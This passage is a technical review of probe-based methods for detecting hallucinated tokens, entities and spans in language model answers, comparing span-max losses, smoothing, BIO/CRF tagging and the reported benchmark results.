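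The second sum runs over the annotated spans $s$ and compares only the highest probability in each span with the span's label. The share $\omega$ grows during training, so the probe learns mostly from single tokens at first and increasingly from whole spans. The phrase "born in 2002" from the first section gives a numerical example of the effect. Suppose the person was born in 2005, the annotator marked the whole phrase, and the model split it into "born", "in", "20" and "02". All four tokens have the label 1, but only the last is false. Suppose also that the probe already gives a high probability only to that last token.

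| Token | Label | Probability | Token-wise loss (before the weight of 10) | Counts in the span-max term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| born | 1 | 0.05 | 3.00 | no |
| in | 1 | 0.05 | 3.00 | no |
| 20 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.61 | no |
| 02 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | yes |

The token-wise loss is 7.7, and nearly all of it comes from the three tokens that the probe correctly scored low. The gradient, $p_i - y_i$, determines how far training moves each logit. It pushes "born", "in" and "20" upward with a combined strength of 2.7 and "02" with a strength of only 0.1. Over enough training, this makes the probe flag the word "born". The span-max term gives a loss of 0.11 for the same four scores and ignores the first three tokens. Averaging within the span would not help, because the mean probability is 0.30 and a wider span would lower it further.

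A probe trained on the span-max term alone would get no training signal from text outside the entities, and early in training the highest-scoring token in a span is largely arbitrary. These are plausible reasons to keep the token-wise sum and to start with it, but they are guesses at the motive.

Labelling the exact false tokens could avoid the problem. *Try training token-level probes* reports a short research sprint that did this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Claude 3.5 Haiku marked the false tokens in about 100 wrong answers, but it skipped tokens in around 10% of the texts, marked nothing in around 30%, and treated multi-token words inconsistently. The probe mostly gave high scores to the decisive wrong word. It also classified whole statements better than a probe trained on averaged hidden states, but the two had different test splits, and the token probe transferred poorly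 to statements in another format. Labelling wider spans and taking the maximum score within each is much easier for the annotator.

### Results, counted by entity

At test time Obeso and colleagues again score each annotated entity by its highest token, so the AUC measures how well the scores separate hallucinated entities from supported ones. Besides the linear probe, they tested one that adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable matrices inside the model's layers. The adapters change the hidden states to make them easier for the probe to read.

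The main competing method is semantic entropy. For each entity, it takes the answer up to that point, samples ten continuations from the model, groups them by meaning using GPT-4.1, and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. For an answer with 40 entities, semantic entropy needs 400 extra continuations, while the probe needs none. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test set | Item scored | Semantic entropy, AUC | Linear probe, AUC | LoRA probe, AUC | LoRA probe, recall at 10% false positives |
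|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Entity | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| LongFact++ | Entity | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| HealthBench | Entity | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA | The one entity that answers the question | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| MATH | Whole solution | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

At a false positive rate of 10% per entity, a long answer will typically contain several false flags. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemma-3-12B on LongFact++ prompts. Their annotator found about 65 entities in an average answer, of which 42 were supported, 15 were unsupported and the rest were undecidable. At the LongFact operating point, a probe would flag 11 of the 15 unsupported entities and 4 of the supported ones. If false flags were independent, an answer with 42 supported entities and no others would have no flags about 1%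 of the time.

HealthBench is a set of medical conversations that Obeso and colleagues kept out of training, and the probes do as well on it as on LongFact. The TriviaQA scores are a little too high for every method, because the data include only short quiz questions that the model got right five times out of five or wrong five times out of five. Questions that the model sometimes gets right would presumably be harder to classify.

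Solutions to the competition problems in MATH have no names or dates to mark, so Obeso and colleagues scored each of 500 solutions by its highest token score and labelled it by whether the final answer was correct. The probe was trained only on entities, and its AUC of 0.88 suggests that it detects something broader than invented names. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, semantic entropy (0.852) scored slightly higher than the linear probe (0.845). A probe could also rank wrong solutions above right ones to some extent without detecting any mathematical mistake, because hard problems tend to need longer solutions and produce more wrong answers, and the highest token score rises with length.

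Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues looked for shortcuts of this general kind in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). They left the reasoning in each text unchanged and either replaced the final answer with the correct one or deleted the lines that announce it. These edits should barely affect a detector that judges the reasoning, but the AUC of several detectors changed substantially. The detectors read only text, not hidden states. The same two edits would be easy to try on a probe, alongside a baseline that ranks solutions by length alone.

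Short answers take much less work to label than long ones, since each needs only one comparison with the known answer. Obeso and colleagues therefore tried training linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA alone. On long answers, these probes scored about 0.10 AUC below probes trained on long answers, no matter how much short-answer data they were trained on. On short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones. Labeled long answers therefore seem to be necessary, despite the extra work.

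Asking the model directly is no substitute either. When Obeso and colleagues quoted a sentence from a long answer back to the model and asked whether it contained a hallucination, the AUC was between 0.58 and 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA. Fine-tuning the model to answer this question barely helped.

A probe attached to one model also works on text that another model wrote. Across the five models, the AUC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUC on the model's own text, and probes on larger models did better regardless of which model wrote the text. This is evidence against the idea that the probe detects a signal of invention available only to the model that wrote the text. The probe seems instead to detect when a detail conflicts with what the reading model knows, which is possible with any model that has enough knowledge. The drawback is that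 using a second model requires an extra forward pass. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) studies the same cross-model question with probes that label spans in the output of smaller models.

### What the adapters cost

Unlike the linear probe, the adapters can change what the model writes, because the model generates its text with the altered layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, a LoRA probe trained without any restraint raised the AUC on LongFact from 0.854 to 0.894. But the altered model won only 36% of comparisons with the original on a test of general answer quality, where 50% would mean no change, and its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%.

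Obeso and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss that penalizes differences between the altered model's next-token probabilities and the original model's. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the AUC was still 0.890, the win rate was 52.8% and the MMLU score was 71.2%. The damage can thus be avoided while keeping nearly all of the gain in detection.

### Stopping the answer at the first alarm

If a probe runs during generation, the system can act before the user reads the error. Obeso and colleagues tried the simplest action on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that models often get wrong. As soon as the probe's probability for any token exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer and says that it doesn't know. This applies the "flag if any token passes" rule from the first table of aggregation rules to every token, not only those inside entities.

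With a threshold of 0.5, the share of questions Llama-3.3-70B answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, and the share of those answers that were correct rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. Per 100 questions, correct answers fell from about 21 to 10 and wrong answers from about 55 to 9.

| Model | Correct answers, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
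| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 → 1.1 | 8.1 → 1.1 | 46% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2 → 9.6 | 54.9 → 9.5 | 55% | 83% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.5 → 2.9 | 24.0 → 4.7 | 48% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4 → 2.1 | 54.4 → 7.1 | 61% | 87% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.4 → 1.3 | 75.0 → 9.9 | 71% | 87% |

The probe removes about three quarters of Llama-3.3-70B's answers, including 55% of the right ones and 83% of the wrong ones. Choosing as many at random would have removed about 75% of each, so the probe does discriminate, though not sharply. Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much harm an error does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the unmonitored model scores 21 minus 55, a clear loss, and the monitored model roughly breaks even, as would a system that never answers.

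Obeso and colleagues conclude that giving up about half of the correct answers makes the method impractical for now. The answers in this experiment are also short. In a thousand-token answer, the any-token rule would produce all the false alarms calculated earlier. The entity-level AUCs can't be used to estimate them, because they exclude every token between entities.

### Errors that no single entity contains

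One of the spans Claude extracted is "Never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". The Senate and the senator are both real, so if the phrase is wrong, the error is in the relation between them. Obeso and colleagues call such errors relational, and their annotator tends to mark the whole phrase. Long spans are a minority. In Llama-3.1-8B's answers to LongFact++ prompts, the median span had 5 tokens and one in ten had 13 or more.

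The maximum token score is a less natural choice for these long spans, because no single token carries the error and a correct 13-token phrase has more chances of a stray high score than a two-token date. Other data sets contain far more long spans. The label counts in *External Observers May See More Clearly* for PsiloQA, a question-answering set with marked hallucinated passages, imply an average hallucinated span of 12 tokens in answers by SmolLM2 and 27 in answers by TinyLlama, both very small models.

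Some errors also can't be detected at the word where they occur. *Try training token-level probes* gives the example "The human heart has two chambers". At "two", the sentence could still continue with "atria" and be true. A probe that reads from left to right can therefore flag the error at "chambers" at the earliest, even though "two" is the wrong word. The training labels also don't cover faulty reasoning or text that contradicts a document the user supplied, despite what the result on MATH may suggest.

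### How far to trust figures built on noisy labels

Despite its 84% agreement on the Wikipedia test, the annotator could wrongly flag many entities in real answers. Suppose a quarter of the entities in those answers are wrong. At the error rates from the test, out of 1,000 entities the annotator would correctly flag about 202 of the 250 wrong ones and falsely flag about 119 of the 750 correct ones. More than a third of the entities it labelled as hallucinated would therefore be correct, even though about 83% of its labels would be right overall.

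The assumption of a quarter is plausible because it implies that the annotator flags about a third of the entities it labels, and the annotator used by Prasad and colleagues found 34% of Gemma's entities either unsupported or impossible to settle. Under these rates, a perfect detector would score an AUC of only about 0.81, because the mislabelled third of the positives would rank no higher than the negatives. The LoRA probe reached 0.90. Either the annotator makes fewer false flags on real answers than on rewritten Wikipedia text, or the probe has partly learned to predict the annotator's errors, such as a tendency to flag obscure names. The AUC can't show which explanation is right, since the same annotator labelled both the training and the test data.

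Prasad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check every entity twice and kept a verdict only when both runs agreed. This removes random errors but not consistent ones. Human labels for a few hundred test entities would give a much better idea of how accurate the remaining verdicts are.

### Nonlinear probes and a softer maximum

Three months after Obeso and colleagues' paper, Liang and Wang (2025) published a follow-up, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model. They trained on the same kind of annotated answers but replaced the linear probe with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that can draw curved boundaries between sound and false tokens. They also replaced the maximum token score within a span with a softmax-weighted score, so training adjusts several tokens of a span at once.

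Liang and Wang add two further terms to their loss. A focal loss reduces the influence of tokens that the probe already classifies easily, which matters when almost all tokens are sound. A sparsity penalty discourages high scores all over the text. When they removed the loss terms one at a time, removing the focal loss lowered AUC the most, by 0.37. Removing the soft span term lowered AUC by only 0.013, but it lowered recall at a 10% false positive rate by 0.17. This is the clearest evidence in this line of work that scoring by span helps at strict thresholds, which matter most.

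The MLP probe's advantage over the linear probe varies a great deal between data sets. On LongFact, the MLP probe had an AUC of 0.953 against 0.902 for the linear probe, but their recall at a 10% false positive rate was similar (0.702 against 0.689). On TriviaQA, recall at the same false positive rate was 0.69 for the MLP probe and 0.17 for the linear probe. On HealthBench, the linear probe had the higher AUC, 0.965 against 0.955.

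These figures are not comparable to those of Obeso and colleagues, because Liang and Wang count tokens rather than entities. Most tokens in a long answer are function words and punctuation far from any entity, and a probe gets easy credit for scoring them low. With a linear probe on the same base model and prompt set, Obeso and colleagues measured 0.84 per entity, while Liang and Wang measured 0.90 per token. A 10% false positive rate per token means about 100 wrongly flagged tokens in a clean answer of 1,000 tokens, while the same rate per entity means 4 wrongly flagged entities out of 42.

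Some of the reported results also call for caution. AUC and accuracy agree to four decimal places in all eight probe rows, which would almost never happen with two different measures. Liang and Wang describe the language model as frozen, yet their loss includes the penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. That penalty is always zero for a frozen model, but removing it changes the AUC by 0.023. The entropy baseline scores 0.31 on TriviaQA, far worse than chance, where Obeso and colleagues found 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B.

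On the augmented version of LongFact, the MLP probe had an AUC of 0.94 but caught only 8% of the hallucinated tokens at its working threshold. The linear probe caught 58%, despite a lower AUC.

### Finding the entities first

In all the entity results so far, the annotator supplied the spans, but a deployed system has to find them itself. Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, built this step for Gemma-3-12B, a newer model than any of the original five. They used LongFact++ prompts and their own labels for about 5 million entities in almost 77,000 answers, so their work is not a replication.

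Their system uses two probes. A localisation probe, a small four-layer transformer, splits the text into entities by predicting whether each token belongs to the same entity as the token before it. A classification probe then pools all the hidden states within an entity using attention weights, as in the first section's attention rule, and returns a single probability that the entity is false. It uses no maximum, and it can pool across the whole entity because it waits until the entity is complete. Prasad and colleagues found the two-step design critical for reliable detection.

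With the annotator's spans, the classification probe had an AUC of 0.94. In live use, the spans came from the localisation probe and the hidden states from a retrained version of the model. At a fixed threshold of 0.7, the system had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56. In the average answer, with 15 unsupported entities, it would catch about 8 and raise 1 or 2 false flags, a false positive rate of roughly 3 or 4% per supported entity. Part of the gap between 0.94 and these figures arises because AUC measures ranking across all thresholds, while precision and recall depend on the one chosen. Prasad and colleagues did not tune the threshold for the test.

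When the system flags a suspicious entity, a separate prompt points the model to it, and the model keeps, retracts or corrects it. The system inserts any retraction or correction into the text, and the model continues the answer from there. Prasad and colleagues train the model to do this well with reinforcement learning, using two further probes to supply the reward.

Together with a selection step that picks the best of 32 candidate corrections, the pipeline reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of that, 35 points came from later text, since a model that has just corrected itself in writing makes fewer mistakes afterwards. Only 13 points came from repairs to the flagged entities, and 10 from a model that hallucinated less to begin with. The number of entities per answer fell only from 63.6 to 59.1, so the improvement does not come mainly from saying less, which was the drawback on SimpleQA. In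 rare cases, repeated corrections made the text degenerate. The same annotation pipeline produced both the training labels and the final score, so the earlier doubts about label noise also apply to the 58%.

### Thresholds on newer models

*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) reports per-token detection on two models, Gemma-4-26B and OLMoE-1B-7B. Both models send each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks, and the detectors read signals from these blocks. The study does not use the entity labels of Obeso and colleagues, so it cannot confirm their figures, but it shows that tuned thresholds can fail on new data. It measures F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, at a threshold tuned in advance. On Gemma-4-26B, the classifier with the best AUC for ranking tokens lost much of its F1 because the tuned threshold did not carry over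 to other data sets. For both models, one comparison method scored an F1 of zero on a set of questions about current events because its threshold was in the wrong place, even though its ranking of the tokens still contained information.

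## Turning token scores into marked spans of text

Many errors lack the fairly clear boundaries that entities have. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers from a document that the user or a search step supplied, and any phrase in the answer can contradict the document or go beyond it. A hallucination here means text that the document doesn't support, even if it is true. To highlight a hallucination, the detector has to use the token scores to find where it begins and ends.

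### How long the errors are

Itkin measured the hallucinated spans in RAGTruth for *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*. The corpus holds 17,790 answers with about 2.3 million words, in which annotators marked 13,277 separate spans. The median span is 5 words long and the mean is 9.4. About 10.5% of the spans are a single word, 40.6% have two to five words, 39.8% have six to twenty, and 9.2% are longer. The probability that a word is hallucinated is 0.902 if the previous word is hallucinated and 0.006 if it is not.

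If each label depended only on the one before it, a span would have a 0.098 probability of ending at each word and would last 10.2 words on average, close to the real mean. But only 40% of spans would be five words or shorter, compared with 51% in RAGTruth, which has many short errors and a few very long ones.

Itkin calculates that knowing the previous word's label removes 76% of the uncertainty about the next label, and that knowing the labels on both sides removes 91%. A detector has only noisy scores for the neighbouring words, not their labels, so it can recover only part of this information.

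### Thresholding each token and joining neighbours

Suppose a document describes a ferry that carries mail each day, and a model generates the sentence "The ferry carries forty cars and sixty passengers each day". An annotator marks "forty cars and sixty passengers" as one unsupported span. The table gives invented token scores that dip at "and", along with the results of three methods. The smoothed scores use a persistence setting of 0.9. The tag scores split each raw score into "begin" (B) and "inside" (I), and the remainder goes to "outside" (O).

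| Token | Raw score | Above 0.5 | Smoothed score | Tag scores B / I / O | Best single tag | Best tag path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | no | 0.03 | 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.90 | O | O |
| ferry | 0.1 | no | 0.04 | 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.90 | O | O |
| carries | 0.2 | no | 0.19 | 0.15 / 0.05 / 0.80 | O | O |
| forty | 0.9 | yes | 0.82 | 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | B | B |
| cars | 0.8 | yes | 0.87 | 0.20 / 0.60 / 0.20 | I | I |
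| and | 0.3 | no | 0.83 | 0.05 / 0.25 / 0.70 | O | I |
| sixty | 0.9 | yes | 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.55 / 0.10 | I | I |
| passengers | 0.8 | yes | 0.74 | 0.10 / 0.70 / 0.20 | I | I |
| each | 0.1 | no | 0.13 | 0.02 / 0.08 / 0.90 | O | O |
| day | 0.1 | no | 0.08 | 0.02 / 0.08 / 0.90 | O | O |

The simplest method flags every token that scores above 0.5 and joins adjacent flagged tokens into spans. It returns two spans, "forty cars" and "sixty passengers". A reader would hardly mind the split, but the method reports two errors where the annotator marked one.

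*Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) uses a plain threshold of this kind. Its detector is a fine-tuned ModernBERT-large, a text encoder with 0.4 billion parameters that reads the document and the answer together. The detector hides one answer token at a time and compares its representation of the gap with each token in the document. If the best match scores below 0.68, it flags the answer token. The best-matching document token also shows the reader which part of the document to check.

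When a word consists of several tokens, Yamada and Arase flag it only if all of them fall below the threshold. This prevents a single low score from flagging the whole word, but the detector could leave "1871" in the Curie sentence unflagged if only "71" fell below the threshold. Taking the maximum over a known entity span has the opposite effect, because one suspicious token is enough to flag the whole span.

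They tested the method on the question-answering and summarisation parts of RAGTruth, scoring it at the character level. The baselines were LettuceDetect, which trains the same encoder to classify each token directly, and a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that writes out the hallucinated phrases.

| Method | Questions: precision / recall / F1 | Summaries: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Masked-token matching | 40.9 / 82.7 / 54.8 | 42.8 / 38.0 / 40.3 |
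| LettuceDetect | 66.9 / 62.1 / 64.4 | 60.2 / 35.5 / 44.6 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 / 35.6 / 39.8 | 64.1 / 37.9 / 47.6 |

The high recall on questions comes almost entirely from unsupported additions. Across both tasks, the method found 75.8% of the characters in plain additions but 15.8% of those in plain contradictions. A contradiction often closely resembles something in the document, so it gets a high match score, and joining the tokens differently can't fix that. In one missed case, the generated text said that an association had "urged" certain laws that, according to the document, it opposes. The match scored 0.787, well above the threshold.

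*Ask a Local* (2025) selects words whose scores lie at least a tuned number of standard deviations above the answer's mean, then asks a language model to propose a complete phrase around them. In the ferry sentence, the mean is 0.43 and the standard deviation 0.35, so a threshold one standard deviation above the mean selects the same four tokens, and the language model could then add the "and". A relative threshold adapts to answers that score high throughout, but it can select words in an entirely sound answer and may select none in an answer that is wrong from start to finish.

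### Training the scores on graded labels

When the token scores are more accurate, the step that joins tokens into spans has fewer mistakes to fix. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (May 2026) describes TokenHD, which flags tokens using a threshold of 0.5 and joins neighbouring ones, but most of the work went into the labels. TokenHD is trained to detect faulty steps in mathematical solutions rather than conflicts with a document. Its detectors are models from the open Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to score the tokens of text written by GPT-4o-mini.

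Four critic models marked faulty passages in about 49,000 training solutions. Each critic reviewed a solution several times, and a token's label is the share of reviews in which it was marked. If a critic marks "forty cars" in every review but "and" in only one of four, "and" gets 0.25. The labels therefore reflect uncertainty about where a faulty passage begins and ends.

Min, Pang and colleagues combined the four critics' labels into one by learning a weight for each critic on a small validation set, because a plain average gives weak critics as much influence as strong ones. The weighted labels had a token-level F1 of 78.2 against labels from the stronger models GPT-5 and o3, compared with 60.2 for the plain average. Detectors trained on the weighted labels also did better than detectors trained only on labels from o4-mini, the best single critic. The ablations don't compare graded labels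 with rounded ones, so the gain from grading is unknown.

With ordinary cross-entropy, the best prediction for a token is its average label, so a score of 0.5 would mean that half the reviews marked it. TokenHD departs from this because faulty tokens are rare. Its loss multiplies the term for hallucinated tokens by the share of low-scoring tokens and the other term by the share of high-scoring ones. If 5% of tokens score high, these weights are 0.95 and 0.05, and the best prediction for a token with an average label of 0.25 is

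$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.25}{0.95 \times 0.25 + 0.05 \times 0.75} \approx 0.86.$$

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would then flag any token whose expected label is above 0.05. The weighting raised F1 on all four mathematical test sets at a matched rate of false flags, but it means the scores can't be read as levels of agreement.

On faulty solutions to Math-500, a set of competition problems, the smallest detector scored an F1 of 63.6. Its untrained base model scored 9.9 when prompted to mark errors. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model QwQ scored 55.1, and o4-mini scored 71.4. On fault-free solutions to the same problems, the smallest detector left 94.8% of tokens unflagged and the largest left 98.7%.

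The scores depend on the domain. An 8-billion-parameter detector trained only on mathematics had an F1 of 49.4 on programming problems, and adding programming examples to the training set raised this to 73.6. GPT-5 and o3 produced the reference labels for mathematics and science, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced those for programming. Human raters, assisted by another model, rated the mathematics and science labels 4.63 out of 5 and the programming labels 4.55.

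### Smoothing with a model of label persistence

A second way to close the gap at "and" is to build into the calculation that errors tend to continue from one token to the next. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) does this for answers based on retrieved documents. It scores text after it has been written, and can read the text with a different model from the one that wrote it.

The reading model processes each answer twice, once with the documents in front of it and once without. For answer token $i$, the method takes the last-layer hidden state in both cases and subtracts:

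$$\Delta h_i = h_i^{\text{with}} - h_i^{\text{without}}.$$

The idea is that documents should change a token's hidden state more when they support the token than when it is invented. This fails when an answer takes a fact from the document and later reasons from it, because the later token draws on the earlier sentence. CORTEX therefore also computes a residual, $\Delta h_i$ minus the attention-weighted average of the differences at earlier answer tokens. A small neural network takes both vectors and returns a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1.

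The smoothing step assumes that each token has a hidden label, 1 for hallucinated and 0 for sound, and that neighbouring labels agree with probability $p$. A score of 0.3 counts as weight 0.3 for label 1 and 0.7 for label 0. The forward pass then moves through the answer from left to right, adding up the weights of all label sequences that end in each label:

$$F_i(1) = s_i\,[\,p\,F_{i-1}(1) + (1-p)\,F_{i-1}(0)\,]$$

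$$F_i(0) = (1-s_i)\,[\,p\,F_{i-1}(0) + (1-p)\,F_{i-1}(1)\,]$$

It starts from $F_1(1) = s_1/2$ and $F_1(0) = (1-s_1)/2$. A backward pass computes matching weights $B_i$ from the tokens to the right. Multiplying the two weights gives each label a total, $W_1 = F_i(1)\,B_i(1)$ for hallucinated and $W_0 = F_i(0)\,B_i(0)$ for sound, and the smoothed score is the share that belongs to label 1:

$$\tilde{s}_i = \frac{W_1}{W_0 + W_1}.$$

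With $p = 0.9$, the score of "and" in the ferry sentence rises from 0.3 to 0.83. The tokens up to "cars" give odds of 4.9 to 1 for label 1. The chance of a label change between "cars" and "and" lowers these to 3.3 to 1. The raw score of 0.3 corresponds to odds of 0.43 to 1, and multiplying by these gives 1.4 to 1. The tokens after "and" multiply the odds by another 3.5, giving 4.9 to 1, or a score of 0.83. The method now marks one span of five tokens, as the annotator did.

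Furumai and colleagues tested CORTEX on the question-answering part of RAGTruth (5,934 answers) and on HalluRAG (2,243 answers), with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B as reading models. GPT-4o labelled HalluRAG sentence by sentence, and Furumai and colleagues labelled every token in a hallucinated sentence 1. Their main measure is average precision, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking scores about the share of tokens that are hallucinated, roughly 0.05 on RAGTruth.

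With Qwen3-8B on RAGTruth, using the differences $\Delta h$ alone gave an average precision of 0.473. Adding the residual raised it to 0.534, and smoothing then raised it to 0.594. The AUC rose from 0.907 to 0.916 and then to 0.937.

Smoothing can be applied to any token scores, so Furumai and colleagues also applied it to two strong baselines, SAPLMA and RAGLens. SAPLMA is a probe on hidden states from a single reading. RAGLens uses sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into many rarely active features. The table gives average precision before and after smoothing with $p = 0.993$.

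| Method | RAGTruth, Qwen3-8B | RAGTruth, Mistral-7B | HalluRAG, Qwen3-8B | HalluRAG, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.418 → 0.508 | 0.403 → 0.497 | 0.658 → 0.713 | 0.619 → 0.713 |
| RAGLens | 0.458 → 0.507 | 0.424 → 0.526 | 0.638 → 0.767 | 0.560 → 0.742 |
| CORTEX | 0.534 → 0.594 | 0.486 → 0.547 | 0.725 → 0.752 | 0.686 → 0.730 |

The paper's main comparison is between smoothed CORTEX and unsmoothed baselines, so it overstates the value of the paired readings. When every method is smoothed, CORTEX keeps its lead on RAGTruth, though on Mistral-7B its margin over RAGLens shrinks from 0.062 to 0.021. On HalluRAG, RAGLens overtakes it for two of the three reading models. HalluRAG's labels cover whole sentences, which suits a method that spreads high scores to neighbouring tokens.

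The best $p$ depends on how the score is used. Furumai and colleagues used 0.993 to rank tokens and 0.93 to judge whole answers by their highest token score, because strong smoothing can distort the maximum. Performance changes little near either value. A $p$ of 0.993 implies hallucinated runs of 143 tokens on average, far longer than the spans in RAGTruth, probably because a single parameter governs both labels. Sound text in RAGTruth persists with a probability of 0.994, so a chain with separate probabilities for sound and hallucinated text might do better.

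### Tagging tokens as beginning, inside or outside

Thresholding and smoothing both produce one score per token, so neither can separate two adjacent errors. In begin-inside-outside (BIO) tagging, a classifier tags each token as B if it is the first in a span, I if it comes later in the span, and O if it is outside any span. The sequence "B I B I" contains two adjacent spans, which yes-or-no labels would merge into one.

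Choosing the best tag for each token separately can produce an invalid sequence. In the table, "and" gets O and "sixty" gets I, so "sixty" continues a span that has already ended. A conditional random field (CRF) prevents this by adding learned scores for each pair of neighbouring tags. The Viterbi algorithm then finds the tag sequence with the highest total score. At each token, it keeps only the best sequence ending in each tag, and after the last token it traces back from the best of these.

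If we only forbid an I after an O, the best path tags "sixty" as B and returns two spans, as thresholding did. Suppose the CRF also gives a weight of 0.9 to staying inside or outside a span and 0.1 to opening or closing one. The path with one span then scores about 45 times higher than the path with two, because a second span would need another opening and closing.

*External Observers May See More Clearly*, by Gupta and Buscaldi (October 2026), applies BIO tagging to hidden states. The classifiers read ten vectors per token, five from attention modules and five from feed-forward modules. These modules are the ones where the average states of hallucinated and non-hallucinated tokens differ most in direction. The three test sets contain answers by SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), TinyLlama (1.1 billion) and Mistral-7B. Only 265 of 10,985 tokens begin an error for SmolLM2, and 57 of 11,914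 for Mistral.

In the ablation on SmolLM2's answers, adding the CRF to a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sequence in both directions, raised precision for B tags, which mark the beginning of a span, from 0.29 to 0.42 but lowered recall from 0.40 to 0.24. F1 fell from 0.33 to 0.31 for B tags and from 0.50 to 0.42 for I tags. A classifier that tags each token separately had an F1 of 0.35 for B tags, and none of the sequence models beat it on that data set.

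The choice of the ten vectors may not matter much either. With one random choice of layers, every classifier on SmolLM2's answers had an F1 for B tags at least as high as with the chosen vectors, up to 0.44 for the separate tagger.

Gupta and Buscaldi also ran one model on another's text. Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, detected the beginnings of SmolLM2's errors better than SmolLM2's own states did, with an F1 of 0.48 against 0.35 for the separate tagger. This could reflect greater knowledge, since Gemma 2 is the more capable model. For a fairer test, they ran the smaller SmolLM2 on Mistral-7B's answers. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (nearly the same as average precision) for B tags.

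| Classifier | Mistral-7B's own states | SmolLM2's states |
|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| BiLSTM | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| BiLSTM with CRF | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| BiLSTM with attention and CRF | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| Pretrained BERT encoder with CRF | 0.043 | 0.079 |
| Random ranking | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The smaller observer scores higher only when the classifier includes a CRF. The test set has 57 beginnings and each classifier was trained only once, so differences of 0.02 to 0.05 could easily be due to chance. The result fits the finding of Obeso and colleagues that a probe on one model works on text from another, but it is weak evidence that outside observers are better.

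When B tags are rare, a CRF can also end up tagging almost every token O. When Gemma 2 processed Mistral's answers through the BERT encoder, precision for B tags was 1.00 but recall was 0.02, with only one of 57 beginnings tagged correctly. In the master's thesis *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, Preiß (2025) found a similar problem on ReFact, a set of texts with hidden false facts. The classifiers reached up to 96% accuracy but located the false spans poorly, probably because nearly all tokens are outside those spans.

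A CRF's raw tag scores can rank tokens poorly because they leave out the transitions, which carry part of what the CRF has learned. Itkin found that ranking tokens by these scores gave an AUC of 0.666, while the forward-backward calculation on the same model gave 0.845.

### Learning persistence from the sequence

A recurrent network can learn how errors persist without any fixed rule. The detector in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* uses 33 numbers per word and no hidden states. Twenty describe the text (such as whether the word occurs in the source), seven come from a model that predicts whether the source implies the sentence, and six measure how unlikely the word is under TinyLlama. A bidirectional recurrent network (BiGRU) turns the sequence of these numbers into scores.

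On RAGTruth, logistic regression on the same 33 numbers had an AUC of 0.730 and the BiGRU 0.840, averaged over ten runs. Itkin split this gap into three parts. A nonlinear classifier that scores each word alone reached 0.765, and a BiGRU trained on shuffled words reached 0.791. The remaining 0.049, the largest part, comes from word order.

Detectors performed fairly well on answers from a language model left out of training, with a mean AUC of 0.808, but less well on a different data set. A detector trained on PsiloQA, where 53% of tokens are hallucinated, had an AUC of 0.744 on RAGTruth, and one trained on RAGTruth had an AUC of 0.634 on PsiloQA.

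The BiGRU ranked tokens well but marked spans poorly, with a span-level F1 of 0.394 against 0.589 for LettuceDetect. LettuceDetect has about 3,000 times as many parameters and learns its own representation of the text. Span-level F1 also depends considerably on how the evaluator matches spans.

Itkin also tested probes on the generating models' hidden states. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.543 on Llama-2-7B's answers and 0.574 on Mistral-7B's, and a BiGRU on the same states had about 0.63. These are well below the roughly 0.88 that Furumai and colleagues measured for SAPLMA on RAGTruth. The two tests differ in the model whose states are read, the layers, the classifier and the mix of tasks, and the results don't show which difference matters. A weak result from one probe is therefore little evidence about hidden states in general.

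### What smoothing loses

Smoothing suppresses single-token errors. If the neighbours are certainly sound, an isolated token keeps a smoothed score above 0.5 only if its raw odds exceed $(p/(1-p))^2$, because the label has to change twice. The raw score must therefore exceed 0.988 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.99995 at $p = 0.993$. Single words make up 10.5% of RAGTruth's spans, including wrong numbers and names that a reader would particularly want to see.

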